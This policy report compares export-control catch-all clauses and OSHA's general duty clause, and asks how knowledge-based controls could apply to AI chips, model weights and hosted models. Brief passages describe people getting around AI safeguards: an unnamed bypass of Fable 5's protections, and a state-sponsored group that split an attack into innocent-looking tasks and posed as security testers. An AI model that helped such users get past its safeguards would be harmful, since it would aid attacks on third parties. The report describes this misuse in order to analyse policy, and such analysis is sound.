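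The triggers are much the same as in Article 4, including an optional rule on suspicion, which only ten countries have adopted, again counting Belgium. The European Commission has published guidelines to help exporters check their customers. Such checks are probably harder here than for weapons, because a police force may buy the same interception system to investigate kidnappers or to follow journalists, and the order would look the same either way.

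Article 4 of the EU's export-control regulation covers almost any item, but only for the uses it names, which concern weapons and the military. A company that knew a government would use its software to hunt dissidents did not have to report the sale under Article 4, so the EU needed a new clause.

#### National measures

Articles 9 and 10 leave more to individual countries. Article 9 lets a member state ban or require licenses for exports of unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and draw up its own control list. Under Article 10, if one country has listed an item, the authority in another can require a license for it by informing the exporter of a concern about its use. When one government notices a new danger, others can then control it without waiting for the EU's common list to change.

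### Open items and closed end uses

In most cases, an export-control catch-all can cover any item, but only for end uses that officials have already named. It can cover a food-industry pump used to enrich uranium even if no one predicted that use of the pump, as long as officials had already named nuclear activities as a use to control.

Suppose the 40 pumps are for a factory that makes counterfeit heart medicine, and the manufacturer knows the pills could kill thousands of patients. The core clauses of Part 744 do not require a license because the factory is not making a weapon, no matter how many people may die or how certain the manufacturer is. Selling the pumps might still be a crime under other laws.

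This design closes only one of the four gaps in AI hazard lists described earlier, which is a new route to a hazard already on the list. For example, it would cover a model that helps make a biological weapon in a way no analyst had foreseen. It would not cover new hazards, hazards the drafters deliberately left out, or harms too small for the list.

Not every clause fits the pattern, as the table shows.

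| Clause | Items covered | Uses or users covered |
|---|---|---|
| US core clauses | All items subject to the regulations | Named nuclear, missile, chemical and biological activities |
| US military clause for Russia and Belarus | All items subject to the regulations | Military uses and users |
| US military clause for China and four other countries | Specified items only, unless BIS informs the exporter otherwise | Military uses and users |
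| US Entity List | Set separately for each entry | Named parties, chosen on broad grounds |
| EU Article 4 | Unlisted dual-use items | Weapons of mass destruction and specified military uses |
| EU Article 5 | Unlisted cyber-surveillance items | Repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law |
| EU Article 9 | Unlisted items chosen by a member state | Any that raise concerns about public security or human rights |

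The US military clause for China is less of a catch-all than its name suggests, because it limits both the items and the uses it covers. The Entity List and Article 9 come closest to covering unforeseen uses, because "national security" and "public security" can include dangers that nobody has described yet. But both require the government to act first. Under the Entity List, an exporter's duty begins only once a name is listed, so the exporter doesn't have to guess what might offend American foreign policy. Legislators have generally left the harm undefined when an official decides, and defined it more narrowly when private companies must recognize it themselves.

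### How often the clauses are used

The public figures don't show how many export licenses result from a catch-all. In 2024 EU countries issued individual licenses worth €3.2 billion for "other/non-listed items", about 9% of the value of all individual licenses, but that category can also include items that a country controls under its own rules.

According to the European Commission, in 2024 EU countries refused 487 applications for dual-use exports worth €0.2 billion. That is about one refusal for every 38 individual licenses. The Commission doesn't say how many of the refused applications were for unlisted goods. Reported infringements of the export rules rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties from 122 to 144. These figures cover all the dual-use controls, so they can't show whether the catch-all clauses are being enforced.

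The Commission counted 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, 233 of them for systems that intercept telecommunications. Authorities granted 293 licenses and refused 13, or about 4% of the decisions. In 2018, before the present regulation, they granted 131 and refused 27, or 17%, according to EU Monitor. Authorities may have become more lenient, or exporters may have stopped applying when they expected a refusal. The counting rules have also changed, and the figures combine listed and unlisted items, so they are weak evidence about Article 5.

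In the United States, BIS found that 149 businesses, a tiny share of American exporters, applied in 2003 for licenses that the knowledge rules required. But BIS also observed that a company with evidence of a weapons program will either apply for a license or give up the sale. License statistics don't include the sales that companies gave up, so if the clause works mainly by making companies give up sales, the statistics miss its main effect.

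BIS reported 21 criminal convictions and 34 settlements for fiscal year 2003, again across all its export rules. One company, United Calibration, recalled a seminar where an engineer worried that an honest mistake could ruin his small business. A BIS officer reportedly replied that if he didn't want the risk, he should go into another business. This is only the company's account, but it suggests why a rule that few companies ever use can still worry many of them.

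### The attempt to define knowledge more clearly

In October 2004 BIS proposed to change what "knowledge" means. An exporter would be treated as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its position would conclude that the fact was "more likely than not" true. BIS argued that this was easier to understand than "high probability" and would change little, since careful companies already stopped a sale at that point. It also proposed increasing the number of red flags from 12 to 23.

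In return, BIS offered a safe harbor, a procedure that would protect exporters from penalties based on the new test. An exporter would first check the control list and the lists of restricted parties, then investigate any red flags and report to BIS how it had resolved them. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. The exporter could not apply for a license for the same sale in the meantime, and it would lose the protection if it had actually known of a forbidden use.

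Companies had asked for a different kind of safe harbor. Their main complaint was that the catch-all covered trivial goods. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer wrote that makers of products as harmless as shoelaces, hammers and nails had to run compliance programs in case an employee had heard some stray fact about a customer. Sun Microsystems, a computer company, pointed out that "knowledge" is a concept made for individuals. A multinational would have to connect information held by thousands of employees in 90 or more countries to act like one well-informed person. Sun wanted a safe harbor for sellers of low-level goods who checked buyers against the government's lists and had no actual knowledge of a problem.

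The coalition also disputed that the new definition was only a clarification. It compared "high probability" to the "clear and convincing evidence" standard, which is far above 51%, whereas "more likely than not" is the ordinary standard in civil lawsuits. Lawyers for Computer Associates, a software company, argued that asking what a reasonable person would have concluded replaces a knowledge standard with a negligence standard. Under the proposed test, an exporter who honestly failed to notice a weapons program might count as having known about it.

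Critics thought the safe harbor would be almost useless, because exporters with serious doubts could not use it and the rest had little reason to wait 45 days. The coalition also pointed out that if BIS warned one exporter about a customer, it did not have to warn anyone else, so a less careful competitor could make the sale.

One of the new red flags was a customer with known or suspected dealings with embargoed countries. Some of those countries were embargoed only by the United States, so the coalition expected almost every large foreign customer to trigger the flag. If so, the flag would not help a seller decide whom to question.

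These companies stood to gain from lighter duties, and BIS may have been right that careful exporters would have noticed little difference. But if so, the new wording would have done little to prevent weapons programs, and the coalition said it knew of no evidence that the old wording had caused problems. The case against the safe harbor is stronger, because exporters could already get a decision from the government by applying for a license and explaining their concerns.

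The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 18 comments and withdrew the whole proposal in October 2006, concluding in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* that the changes would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective. The "high probability" test remained. The list of red flags has since grown to 29, more than the number that companies objected to in 2004, and many of the additions concern advanced chips. An exporter who wants certainty about an unusual order still has to apply for a license.

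## Applying end-use controls to AI chips, models and services

An exporter can check the buyer and delivery address on an order for AI chips, much as it would for vacuum pumps. The end use is harder to check, because a pump in an enrichment plant does one job, while a cluster of chips can train a model that both writes advertisements and helps design missiles. Models raise another difficulty, because a customer abroad can use one while receiving only text.

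### Chips that train models

BIS (2025) explained in a May policy statement how its catch-all clauses apply to advanced chips used for training AI models. It was concerned that such chips could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. Three activities may need a license:

- exporting chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, that will use them to train a model for a firm headquartered in one of those places
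- transferring chips that are already abroad to someone who will do so
- helping with such training, if the helper is an American

The license requirement depends on whether the seller knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The seller therefore has to know who the training is for and what the model will do. It can usually investigate the customer, but it may have no way to know the model's purpose, because even the firm training a general-purpose model may not have decided how to use it.

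The statement covers few sales if read strictly, but its effect may be wider. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* points out that the statement puts cloud providers on notice that some Chinese customers may be training models for these purposes, which could make it easier for BIS to argue later that a provider knew. BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for supporting such training, even if they had broken no rule.

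BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the same day, adds 11 red flags. These are the most relevant to data centers and cloud providers:

- The data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips.
- A cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.
- The seller can't establish where the customer or its parent company is headquartered.
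- The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when BIS first restricted them.

The last flag applies to every data-center company founded since then, so it does little to separate suspicious buyers from those that are merely new. The power check is more useful. BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough power to run several thousand advanced chips. It also suggests that sellers confirm a data center's claims by visiting it or using independent auditors.

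Suppose a new company in Malaysia orders servers for a 15-megawatt data center. Its main customer is a Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent, which wants to train a model for planning deliveries. The seller can check the power supply, ownership and delivery address, and may find them all as described, but it still can't tell whether the parent will later offer the model to army planners. Under the 2025 statement, the seller could probably go ahead if nothing else pointed to a military use.

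### From purpose to headquarters

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes that sale much easier to classify. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions.

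The new control depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing is involved. A seller can investigate both, and officials can consider the purpose when they review the license application. But these criteria match the danger less closely than purpose does. A Chinese shampoo company training a marketing model may need the same license as a military contractor, while a weapons developer based elsewhere may not trigger this rule. The older catch-all clauses could still cover that developer.

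It is unclear whether BIS can regulate the renting of computing power directly. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill that would let BIS control remote access. At the time, BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the power would apply only if the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill was still in Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The November rule seems to avoid the problem by attaching the license requirement to the chips, which BIS already controls.

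### Weights, answers and access

For models, officials must first decide what the exported item is. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three candidates: the model's weights, the dangerous content it produces, and any use of the running model.

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some weights on the control list. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and, as Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reported, told BIS not to enforce it in the meantime. Lawyers still disagree on how to describe its status: Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the rule rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced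 AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement. The analyst Chris McGuire also told ChinaTalk that the administration was not enforcing the earlier controls. Either way, the rule has no practical force now. It would not have affected the customers of a hosted model anyway, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

A model's answers may already be subject to export controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law covers technical information about controlled products whether a person or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment. Each model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category, although nobody tested the answers by building the items.

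On this view, the developer is the exporter of the model's answer. The developer could face severe liability, since civil penalties for unlicensed exports don't depend on fault, and a user tricking the model would not automatically excuse the developer. This rule is stricter than the catch-all clauses, which require knowledge or a notice. It is also hard to obey, because an expert may need hours to decide whether information is controlled, and the result can depend on the recipient's nationality and on whether the information was already public.

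Of the three, access is the least certain to fall under end-use controls. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat using software in the cloud as an export, provided the customer received no source code or technology. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions.

### The order to shut off two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to model access by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The letter required a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use the Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

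Another company's warning, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, prompted the letter. The company, reportedly Amazon, had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, compared what it unlocked to a cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

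A government notice suits an unlisted danger because it can take effect the same day without a new rule. But Commerce relied partly on a clause about military intelligence in specified countries to restrict every foreign user, whatever the country or purpose. Harvard Law Review finds it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a model as a release of its technology, because the user never sees the weights or the code. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

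Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department exempted some trusted partners on June 26, for Mythos only, and had lifted the restrictions on both models by June 30. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use a temporary category on the control list, with technical parameters that every developer could read. That would be clearer, but BIS would first have to work out which parameters matter.

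### China's draft controls

China's proposed rules are clearer about access. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps, software services or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as the difference between offering a service and transferring the technology behind it.

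The draft would ban some exports outright. Examples in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) include core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve national defense. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already public would be exempt. The consultation closed on November 15, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

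The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own. The exemption serves that aim poorly, because a foreign criminal can request such software through a website as easily as from his own copy of the model. The provider of a hosted service can at least cut him off. The exemption makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China.

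China also has a true catch-all, in Article 12 of its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020. An exporter needs a license for unlisted goods, technologies or services if it knows or should know, or the authorities have told it, that they may endanger national security and interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or serve terrorism. This is broader than the American and European clauses in two ways. "Should know" resembles the reasonable-person test that American companies opposed in 2004, and the exporter must work out which harms count under "national security and interests". Because Article 12 covers services, the API exemption in the separate technology catalog may not protect a Chinese developer that learns a customer is a terrorist.

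### When does a model developer know?

A developer that hosts its own model can see much more than an exporter can. The exporter of the 40 pumps had to rely on the buyer's account of his plans and could not track the pumps after delivery. The developer receives every request, can compare requests across accounts, and can stop the service halfway through a project. Its records are in one place rather than scattered among thousands of employees.

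In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations. The hackers had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be testing a client's defenses. Anthropic noticed the pattern, investigated for about ten days and closed the accounts. A chip seller could not have detected the misuse or cut off access, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets before Anthropic did.

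The number of users makes it harder to decide what the developer knows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model handles 10 million conversations a day, that 10 of them concern a weapons program, and that a classifier catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it will flag 9 real cases and about 10,000 innocent ones, so each flag has about a 0.09% chance of being real. Checking every flag for ten minutes would occupy about 200 people full-time.

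Now suppose a second automated check, equally accurate and independent of the first, examines the flagged conversations. It passes on about 18, of which 8 are real. Staff can easily read 18 conversations, but until they do, each has only about a 45% chance of being real. That is probably too low to count as an "awareness of a high probability", the American test for knowledge. The developer can therefore be nearly certain that somebody is using its model for weapons work without legally knowing that any particular customer is doing so.

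It would be sensible to apply the export rules by treating each serious flag on a conversation as a red flag. The developer would have to investigate, and could not protect itself by leaving the conversation unread. There is no official guidance on how quickly it would have to act. An exporter can hold a shipment while it asks questions, but a model may have answered the customer before anyone looks into the flag. A rule for developers would therefore need a time limit, or a power to suspend the account during the review.

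#### Privacy and false alarms

Privacy makes this harder because BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind", and a developer that deletes conversations immediately limits what it can learn. The developer may have promised a hospital or law firm that it would delete them, for reasons unrelated to avoiding responsibility. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and said that the change had "real costs" for it with customers. If deleting data counted as willful blindness, developers would have to keep everyone's conversations to catch a few criminals, but a careless developer could escape the rule by keeping nothing if deletion never counted.

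False alarms also affect more people than they do in the export trade, where misjudging an order delays one sale. A developer that tightens a filter may turn away thousands of students and security researchers at once. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. Companies' threat reports mostly describe cases they caught, so they are poor evidence of how often the companies flag legitimate users or miss misuse.

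### Resold access and identity checks

A developer may not know who its users are. Many people reach a model through another company's app or a cloud platform, and the developer may see only that company's account. Others buy access from unauthorized resellers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. At an average of fewer than 700 exchanges each, many of the accounts could have looked ordinary until Anthropic linked them.

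Know-your-customer rules, which require businesses to verify who their customers are, could help with this. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The 2025 guidance relies on written assurances instead. BIS suggests that a chip seller ask a cloud provider to confirm that it is not providing chips to train models for firms headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, and to pass the export requirements on to its own customers.

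Model developers could ask resellers for similar assurances. After the June letter, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. With reliable checks, Anthropic might have been able to keep the models running for Americans.

However, identity checks are likely to achieve less for models than for computing power. Training a powerful model takes a large and expensive cluster, so a cloud provider can concentrate on a few big customers. A harmful request to a finished model may cost only a few cents, and a developer would have to check millions of people to find the one who made it. Many dangerous customers would also pass the checks. The man running the $2 billion investment fraud could give his real name, nationality and credit card, and the developer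 would learn about the fraud only by looking at his requests to the model.

| Supplier | What it can learn about the customer | What it can see of the use | What it can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter | Ownership, address, size of the data center | Very little after delivery | Refuse further sales |
| Cloud provider | Account holder, parent company, amount of computing | The scale of the work, but often not its content | Stop renting out the chips |
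| Developer of a hosted model | Account details, but little about a reseller's users | Requests and answers, if it monitors them | Block requests or close the account |
| Publisher of model weights | Often nothing | Nothing once the user has a copy | Almost nothing |

### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately without sending requests to the developer. A catch-all triggered by knowledge of a particular customer's plans will therefore hardly ever apply. The developer may be confident that someone among a million downloaders will misuse the model, but if that were enough to count as knowledge, nobody could lawfully publish a capable model. American export rules also generally exempt information that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on.

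Published models also limit what controls on hosted models can achieve. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot released a capable coding model under a permissive license in the week of the June order, and that its rival Z.ai published the weights of another a few days later. The article argues that an export control could now provide only "friction and time", though it does not claim that either model matched Mythos.

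A government or developer has to act before a model's weights are published. China's registration requirement applies before release, but AsiaOne and ChinaTechNews do not report that it includes any test for dangerous uses. A developer deciding whether to publish has no customer to investigate, so it has to consider what anyone could do with the model.

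## How general-duty clauses work in safety law

Safety law makes whoever runs a workplace responsible for the harm it could do. This general duty leaves employers to work out how to keep people safe. An export-control catch-all depends on a buyer who plans a forbidden use, but the general duty also covers dangers that involve no such buyer.

A duty this broad is hard to enforce. A court can't sensibly punish a company just because someone was hurt, since accidents also happen in well-run factories. American and British law both narrow the duty to questions a court can answer. In the United States, courts consider whether anyone had recognized the danger and whether there was a workable way to reduce it. British courts consider whether people were at risk and, if so, whether the company could reasonably have done more.

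### What the American clause requires

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970. President Nixon had warned it the year before that "new techniques have moved even faster to create newer dangers", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024). The Act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a branch of the Labor Department that writes safety standards and inspects workplaces.

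The Act requires employers to follow OSHA's specific standards, such as those on fall protection. Section 5(a)(1), the general duty clause, also requires them to keep their workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure their employees.

The Secretary of Labor enforces both duties by issuing citations. An employer can contest a citation before a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of OSHA, and then in a federal appeals court. To win a general-duty case, the Secretary must prove four things:

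1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognized the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or actually did.
4. There was a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

The Secretary can satisfy the second element, which triggers the clause, by showing that the employer actually knew of the hazard or that a reasonably prudent person familiar with the industry would have known of it. An employer can therefore break the law over a hazard it had never heard of, if others in its industry had. In some cases the hazard is so obvious that the Commission needs no evidence about the industry.

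OSHA can cite an employer before anyone is hurt, and an injury does not by itself prove a violation.

### Preventable hazards

The fourth element draws heavily on *National Realty*, a 1973 decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. A foreman on a building site was riding on the side of a front-end loader when it toppled off a ramp and killed him. His employer, National Realty, had a policy against riding on equipment, but the Secretary argued that the company had not done enough to enforce it.

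The court accepted that riding on equipment was a recognized hazard but threw out the citation because the Secretary had not shown what else the company should have done. The Congressional Research Service quotes the court's reasoning that a "demented, suicidal, or willfully reckless employee" may get around even the best safety program, so Congress must have meant employers to eliminate only preventable hazards. The Secretary would have to specify the steps an employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to help.

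*National Realty* made cases under this seemingly absolute duty depend on particular precautions. Employers are therefore not liable for every accident, but the clause also requires nothing when everybody in an industry knows about a danger and nobody knows how to reduce it. OpenAI's tracked list has a similar limit because it excludes capabilities that OpenAI cannot measure.

### Killer whales and football

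In February 2010 a killer whale named Tilikum dragged a trainer, Dawn Brancheau, into a pool at SeaWorld in Florida and killed her. No OSHA standard covered work with killer whales, so OSHA cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause for exposing trainers to the animals during performances. OSHA proposed that SeaWorld separate trainers from the whales with barriers or a minimum distance.

SeaWorld argued that it had trained its whales and staff well enough to make close contact safe. In *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014), the D.C. Circuit upheld the citation by two votes to one. The majority found that SeaWorld recognized the hazard, relying partly on the company's own records of earlier incidents and its special precautions for Tilikum. After the death, SeaWorld had stopped letting trainers swim with the whales during shows, and the shows had continued. The majority considered this good evidence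 that the company could keep trainers farther from the whales without destroying its business.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, dissented. He argued that Congress had not authorized the Labor Department to remake sports and entertainment by removing risks that are part of the activity, such as injuries from tackling in football or deaths from driving fast in auto racing. If the department could keep trainers away from whales, he saw no principled reason why it could not ban punt returns or set a speed limit for NASCAR. His objection was largely about who should decide, and he did not think Congress had given the department that power in such vague words.

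The majority thought that tackling is intrinsic to football but that close contact between trainers and whales is not intrinsic to a whale show. This distinction depends heavily on how one describes each activity. If the audience pays to see killer whales perform, trainers can stand behind a barrier, but the barrier would remove much of the appeal of a show in which people and whales perform together. One could also describe football as a game of moving a ball up a field, which players can do without tackling.

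Kavanaugh's argument is strongest for activities whose danger is part of their appeal, but it is weaker as a reading of the clause, which contains no exception for entertainment. *SeaWorld* confirmed that the clause can cover a highly unusual hazard and that a company cannot avoid the duty just by making the hazard part of its product.

### The proposal to exclude inherent risks

OSHA now says that it provisionally agrees with the dissent. On July 1, 2025, it proposed a rule that would exclude some inherently risky work from the clause. The text in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

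- The activity is "integral" to the core work of a professional or a performer.
- The employer cannot eliminate the hazard without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity.
- The employer has made reasonable efforts to control the hazard without changing the nature of the activity.

Under the last condition, a stunt company would still need to provide crash mats and harnesses if these did not spoil the stunt.

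OSHA bases the change partly on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly if it wants an agency to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2022 to block OSHA's requirement that employers with 100 or more workers have them vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. That rule applied across the whole economy, so it is a stretch to treat a whale show as a matter of similar significance.

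OSHA estimates that the proposal would affect only about 1,500 employees and, assuming three such employees per employer, 514 employers. It based this estimate on its judgment that 1% of performers and athletes, and 0.5% of workers in some related jobs, do work that the exclusion would cover.

Critics worry more about the wording than about the estimate. The proposal lists six sectors, including animal performances, extreme sports, combat training and dangerous journalism, but the exclusion is "not limited to" them. It doesn't define "integral" or "fundamentally altering", although OSHA asked for comments on which terms need definitions and whether to close the list. The general duty is already hard to predict because it is open-ended, and an exception without clear limits would make it harder.

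Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause* (2025) reported that worker advocates feared weaker enforcement on heat and ergonomics, which have no federal standards of their own. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA's "Interpretation of the General Duty Clause" proposed rule* strongly opposes any narrowing of the clause. Mondaq's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* argues that the proposal concerns a small set of professional activities and that critics have misunderstood it.

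The defenders are probably right about most jobs. A roofer can work in the shade at noon and still be roofing, so heat would seldom meet the second condition. Emergency response is a harder case, because a firefighter cannot do the job without going near fires.

The rule is not yet law. OSHA extended the comment deadline to November 2025 and scheduled public hearings on this and other deregulatory proposals starting August 19, 2026 (OSHA, 2026). The government's July 2026 agenda still listed the rule at the proposed-rule stage, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and OSHA does not appear to have finalized it since. Until it does, the clause still applies to these activities.

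### Violence in a psychiatric hospital

Two appeals courts upheld general-duty citations in 2026, and in both cases the danger had little to do with defects in the employer's equipment. The first case involved Cedar Springs, a psychiatric hospital where patients repeatedly attacked staff, sometimes with pens and other supplies from the nurses' stations. OSHA has no specific standard on workplace violence in health care, so it cited the hospital under the general duty clause.

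The citation listed seven measures the hospital could have taken, including enclosing the nurses' stations, supplying radios and silent alarms, keeping enough staff on duty, having trained security staff, and investigating each violent incident. A Commission judge upheld the citation and imposed a fine of $13,494.

The Tenth Circuit rejected the hospital's appeal in February 2026. Judge Robert Bacharach's opinion, *Cedar Springs Hospital, Inc. v. Occupational Health and Safety Review Commission* (Bacharach, 2026), deals with several objections that any company might raise against an open duty.

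The hospital said it had complied with the rules of other bodies, including the federal agency that runs Medicare. The court replied that those rules protected patients rather than staff, and that complying with them did not satisfy the hospital's separate duty to take reasonable care of employees.

It also argued that OSHA should have written a standard before penalizing anyone. The court held that OSHA could proceed case by case, especially because the right precautions depend so much on the facts of each workplace. Bacharach added that the hospital would have been liable anyway, because the duty comes from the statute rather than from any standard.

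The court rejected the hospital's third complaint, finding that the hospital had fair notice of what phrases such as "adequate staffing" and "near misses" required. The citation explained the staffing term in detail, and the hospital's own safety policy defined "near misses".

The evidence on cost shows how demanding "feasible" can be. A former chief financial officer testified that the hospital could afford more than 52 extra full-time employees, which would cut its profit margin from 30.3% to 19.1%. The court thought the Commission could treat this as evidence that adding staff was feasible. The Secretary did not have to put an exact price on the measures.

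After the citation, the hospital also enclosed some nurses' stations, bought 100 radios and added staff. The Secretary's experts used these improvements to show that the hospital could have made them earlier. This inference is reasonable, but it gives an employer that plans to contest a citation some reason to delay improvements until the case is over.

*Cedar Springs* made it harder for employers to escape the clause by pointing to other regulators' rules or to the lack of a standard. It did not extend the clause to a new kind of danger, since the D.C. Circuit had upheld a similar citation against another psychiatric hospital in 2020.

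OSHA has won general-duty cases, but an OSHA panel concluded in 2023 that this enforcement had not substantially reduced violence in health care and social services, as Bacharach notes. OSHA has been considering a standard, but the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that the government has moved it to the list of long-term actions. In November 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general opened an audit of OSHA's work on the subject (Occupational Health & Safety's *Labor Department Inspector General Office Opens Audit of OSHA Actions*, 2026).

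### Standing too close to a gas well

The second case began in December 2022 at a gas well in Texas where several contractors were working. A supervisor from one of them opened a valve to release pressure without first making sure that another valve was shut. The sudden pressure burst a corroded pipe, which whipped around and struck several people. Two died, and an employee of a third contractor, TCP Specialists, went to the hospital.

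TCP's job was to lower tools into the well on a cable. It had not supplied the pipe or opened the valve. OSHA cited it anyway because its employees had been standing near the well while others released the pressure. The Secretary proposed keeping employees farther away and restraining the pipe. The Commission's judge accepted the first precaution because TCP controlled where its employees stood, but rejected the second because TCP had no authority to restrain another company's pipe. He set a penalty of $6,250.

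The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision on June 12, 2026, in *TCP Specialists, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (Henderson, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson's opinion applies two limits on how the Secretary may define a hazard. He must describe the hazard by what could injure people, rather than as the absence of the precaution he wants. The hazard must also involve a condition or practice that the employer controls.

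The court rejected TCP's argument that the citation failed on both counts because "standing too close" was just another way of saying "no buffer zone" and other companies controlled the equipment. It said the hazard was the pressurized pipe and valves together with the employees' position during the release, and that TCP controlled that position.

Most of the other evidence came from industry practice. An expert testified that companies routinely keep nonessential workers 100 feet from a well during comparable operations. A TCP supervisor admitted knowing that the pipe could rupture and whip around, and the law treats a supervisor's knowledge as the employer's. TCP had no relevant safety procedures of its own.

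TCP also argued that the clause was too vague because workers in the oil and gas industry are constantly near pressurized equipment. Henderson answered that the citation concerned a particular operation, the release of pressure, rather than pressurized equipment in general. The court also declined to require a 100-foot zone for every such operation.

The case confirms that a company can owe a duty to address a danger that others created, but only within the limits of its own control. An employer therefore cannot assume that the owner of dangerous equipment will take care of safety. The ruling strongly suggests where other well contractors should position their employees, but the exact distance will depend on the facts of each case.

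### How specific standards displace the clause

OSHA uses the general duty clause only where no standard covers the hazard. An inspector who finds a missing guardrail normally cites the standard that specifies what the employer should have installed. OSHA then does not need to prove that the industry recognized the danger of falling.

OSHA issues only a small minority of its citations under the general-duty clause. Most enforcement concerns familiar hazards. *OSHA's Top 10* (2026), from Occupational Health & Safety, lists fall protection as the most frequently cited standard for the sixteenth year in a row. Michael Felsen, a retired Labor Department lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that general-duty cases are "much more labor intensive" and not easy to win, although the clause is the only protection against hazards that no standard covers.

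The small share may understate the clause's effect because it counts only employers whom OSHA has cited. Others presumably fix recognized hazards because they know that OSHA could cite them. Export license statistics similarly leave out the sales that companies abandon.

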